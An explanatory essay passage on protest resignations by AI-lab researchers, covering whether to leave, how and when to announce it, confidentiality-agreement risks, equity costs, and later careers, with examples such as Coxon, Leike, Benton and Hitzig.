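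Whether to resign also depends on the person's job. A pretraining researcher who believes the next model could be catastrophic is helping to build it, and staying does little to make it safer. Coxon therefore had a stronger case for leaving than Leike, whose work might have reduced the danger. Bengio would answer that Leike's work also made OpenAI's products easier to sell, but that is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint that OpenAI gave the work too little computing power.

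A middle course is to join an outside evaluator, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier AI company to underinvest in safety. He wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report near misses as well as incidents, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. An evaluator sees less than an employee does, and only while the company gives it access. But METR can publish its conclusions, which an employee usually can't.

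### Choosing how to go

Someone who has decided to resign still has to choose whether to explain why. Benton announced his departure without a full explanation, then wrote one two weeks later because Coxon's post had made him want to say more. Leaving quietly protects working relationships and still allows an explanation later. But journalists are most interested in a resignation when it happens, so a later explanation may get less attention.

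A farewell letter reaches colleagues who can still act on it. Sofia Liguori and René Mayrhofer both wrote one when they left Google, and the press later quoted both letters. An essay gives the writer room to make an argument, as Robinson's did. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher leaving OpenAI, explained in a New York Times essay why advertising in ChatGPT could push the company to exploit what users confide in it. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted an open letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Sharma's letter was much less specific than Hitzig's essay, so it gave his company less to answer.

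Interviews reach more people but are harder to control. At Stanford in November, Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" and then explained why he was keeping them: "I like money, bro." He was widely ridiculed, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

Timing matters most when a particular decision is at stake. Before the decision, an employee can tell managers privately that she will leave if it goes ahead, which gives them a reason to reconsider. Once she has resigned, they have already lost her, so that reason is gone. Hitzig left while OpenAI was still exploring advertising, so her essay might have affected the outcome. Alex Turner and Caitlin Kalinowski left after their companies had signed military contracts. Their resignations could warn other people, but keeping them was no longer a reason to refuse the deals.

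Her contracts determine what she can safely say, so she should read them with a lawyer before she gives notice. The table assumes an ordinary confidentiality agreement, but a non-disparagement clause might forbid every statement in the table.

| What she wants to say | Risk under a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|
| "I think the company is reckless" | Low, because it is an opinion |
| "Its own published report shows that it skipped a test" | Low, because anyone can check |
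| "Many of my colleagues are frightened" | Fairly low if nobody can be identified; Coxon said something similar |
| "My team didn't get the computing power it was promised" | Higher, unless the company has published the figures; Leike took a similar risk |
| "An unreleased model failed this test" | High in public; the law may protect her if she tells a regulator |

The financial cost varies greatly. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, which would have started vesting after six months. Based on the self-reported pay figures cited earlier, six months of equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000 for a median engineer there. His was probably worth more, because pretraining specialists are scarce and the company was about to go public. But he kept his OpenAI equity, which may be worth far more than what he gave up.

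After Robinson's essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quoted a suggestion that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable. A rich person's warning can still be true, but readers can't judge how much someone gave up by resigning without knowing what they kept. People who still hold shares would do well to disclose this when they announce their resignation, before someone else reveals it.

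A protest resignation doesn't necessarily end a career in AI. Leike and Benton moved to related work at organisations that valued their experience, and Kokotajlo started his own organisation. People whose skills are mainly useful for building larger models may have fewer jobs to choose from if they no longer want to build them. Coxon hopes to work for a nonprofit. Two months after his post, he told AFP that he felt "fine", but its reporter noticed that he sometimes stared into space.
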